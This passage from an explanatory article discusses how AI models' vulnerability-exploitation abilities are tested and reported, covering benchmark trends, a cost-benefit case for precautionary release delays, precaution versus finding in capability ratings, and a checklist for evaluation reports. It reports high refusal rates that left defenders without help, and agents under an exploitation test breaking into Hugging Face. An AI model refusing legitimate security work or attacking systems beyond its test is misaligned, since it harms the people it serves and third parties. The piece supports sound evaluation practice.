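In the same article, Michael Price of the security company VulnCheck clearly understated the pace of improvement. He expected models to get 1% better "every month or every quarter" and to become really good over two to four years. He was discussing the UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview, which he thought showed better planning but not reliable exploitation. He was right about reliability, but a forecast of slow improvement requires a measured trend, and the trend was already much faster. Mythos Preview had exploited ten times as many ExploitGym targets as Opus 4.6, which was only a few months older. The number of bugs exploited in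 OpenAI's Linux searches later rose from 166 to 948 between July and October. The evidence supported the claim that models could not yet exploit vulnerabilities reliably at scale, but that recent ones had improved severalfold within months.

### Acting before there is proof

A developer has good reasons to act before it can prove that a model is dangerous. Direct tests take a long time, and models change quickly. The UK institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and two models solved it within the year. Tests can also be expensive, as OpenAI's $1.2 million search of Linux was, and they can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an exploitation test. The most direct test, an attack on an organisation that has not agreed to it, would be a crime.

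A simple calculation shows how little certainty a precaution may need. Suppose that delaying a release by two weeks to add safeguards costs $200 million, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $5 billion of damage. Both numbers are invented. The delay is worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

200 million / 5 billion = 0.04, or 4%.

A reproduction score or a set of solved challenges could easily raise the chance above 4% while falling far short of proof. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can't take them back. It is weaker for a model the developer runs on its own servers and can withdraw, though not before some damage is done.

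Restricting a model as a precaution can also do harm, which this calculation leaves out. Axios reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates from the leading models, so people trying to fix vulnerabilities were getting less help. Modest evidence is enough to justify a short delay, but the decision to keep a restriction for months should depend on better tests as they become available. OpenAI took this approach with Astra. It paused work that did not meet its stricter controls, kept testing, and released the model with limits on its most advanced security skills.

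A developer may apply the same safeguards as a precaution or because it found that a model has a dangerous capability. A developer that writes "We are treating this model as High" means that it could not rule out the capability and chose to be careful, which can be the right choice even if the model turns out to be harmless. "This model is High" is a factual claim, and it is wrong if the model can't do what the definition of High describes. If readers mistake precautions for findings, they will think a cautious company has built a series of dangerous models, and other developers may cite those ratings as evidence of what AI can do.

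The distinction between a suspicion and a finding also affects when a company's promises apply. OpenAI's rule about halting development applies to a model that has reached Critical. In August, when OpenAI only suspected that Astra had reached that level, it continued some of its work on the model under stricter controls. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before announcing the finding. By then it considered its new safeguards sufficient, so it may have kept to the rule anyway. But a company that delays a finding can also delay the resulting obligations, so it should say in advance what evidence would be enough for a finding.

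### What a report should state

Most of the misleading claims above leave out some of the test's conditions. Five pieces of information, which fit in a few lines, make a result much easier to judge. The table lists them for Astra's browser test. OpenAI provides nearly all of them but does not say how many separate searches it ran, so the result shows that Astra can succeed but not how often.

| What to state | Astra's browser test |
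|---|---|
| Information supplied: source code, a description, a crashing input or the patch | Source code, builds, standard research tools and web access, but no known bug |
| Defences: which were on, which were off, and whether anyone was responding | Some protections missing at first, then the official release; no defenders involved |
| Attempts: the number of runs, the time and money allowed, and whether the score is an average or the best result | Up to 64 copies of the model, for 29 hours and then 12 more; number of runs not given |
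| Human help: who chose the target, built the set-up and gave advice during the run | Experts chose the target, gave the goal and asked for a version that worked on the official release, but offered no ideas |
| Success check: what counted as success, and who or what verified it | Running code outside the browser's sandbox, checked by OpenAI's own experts |
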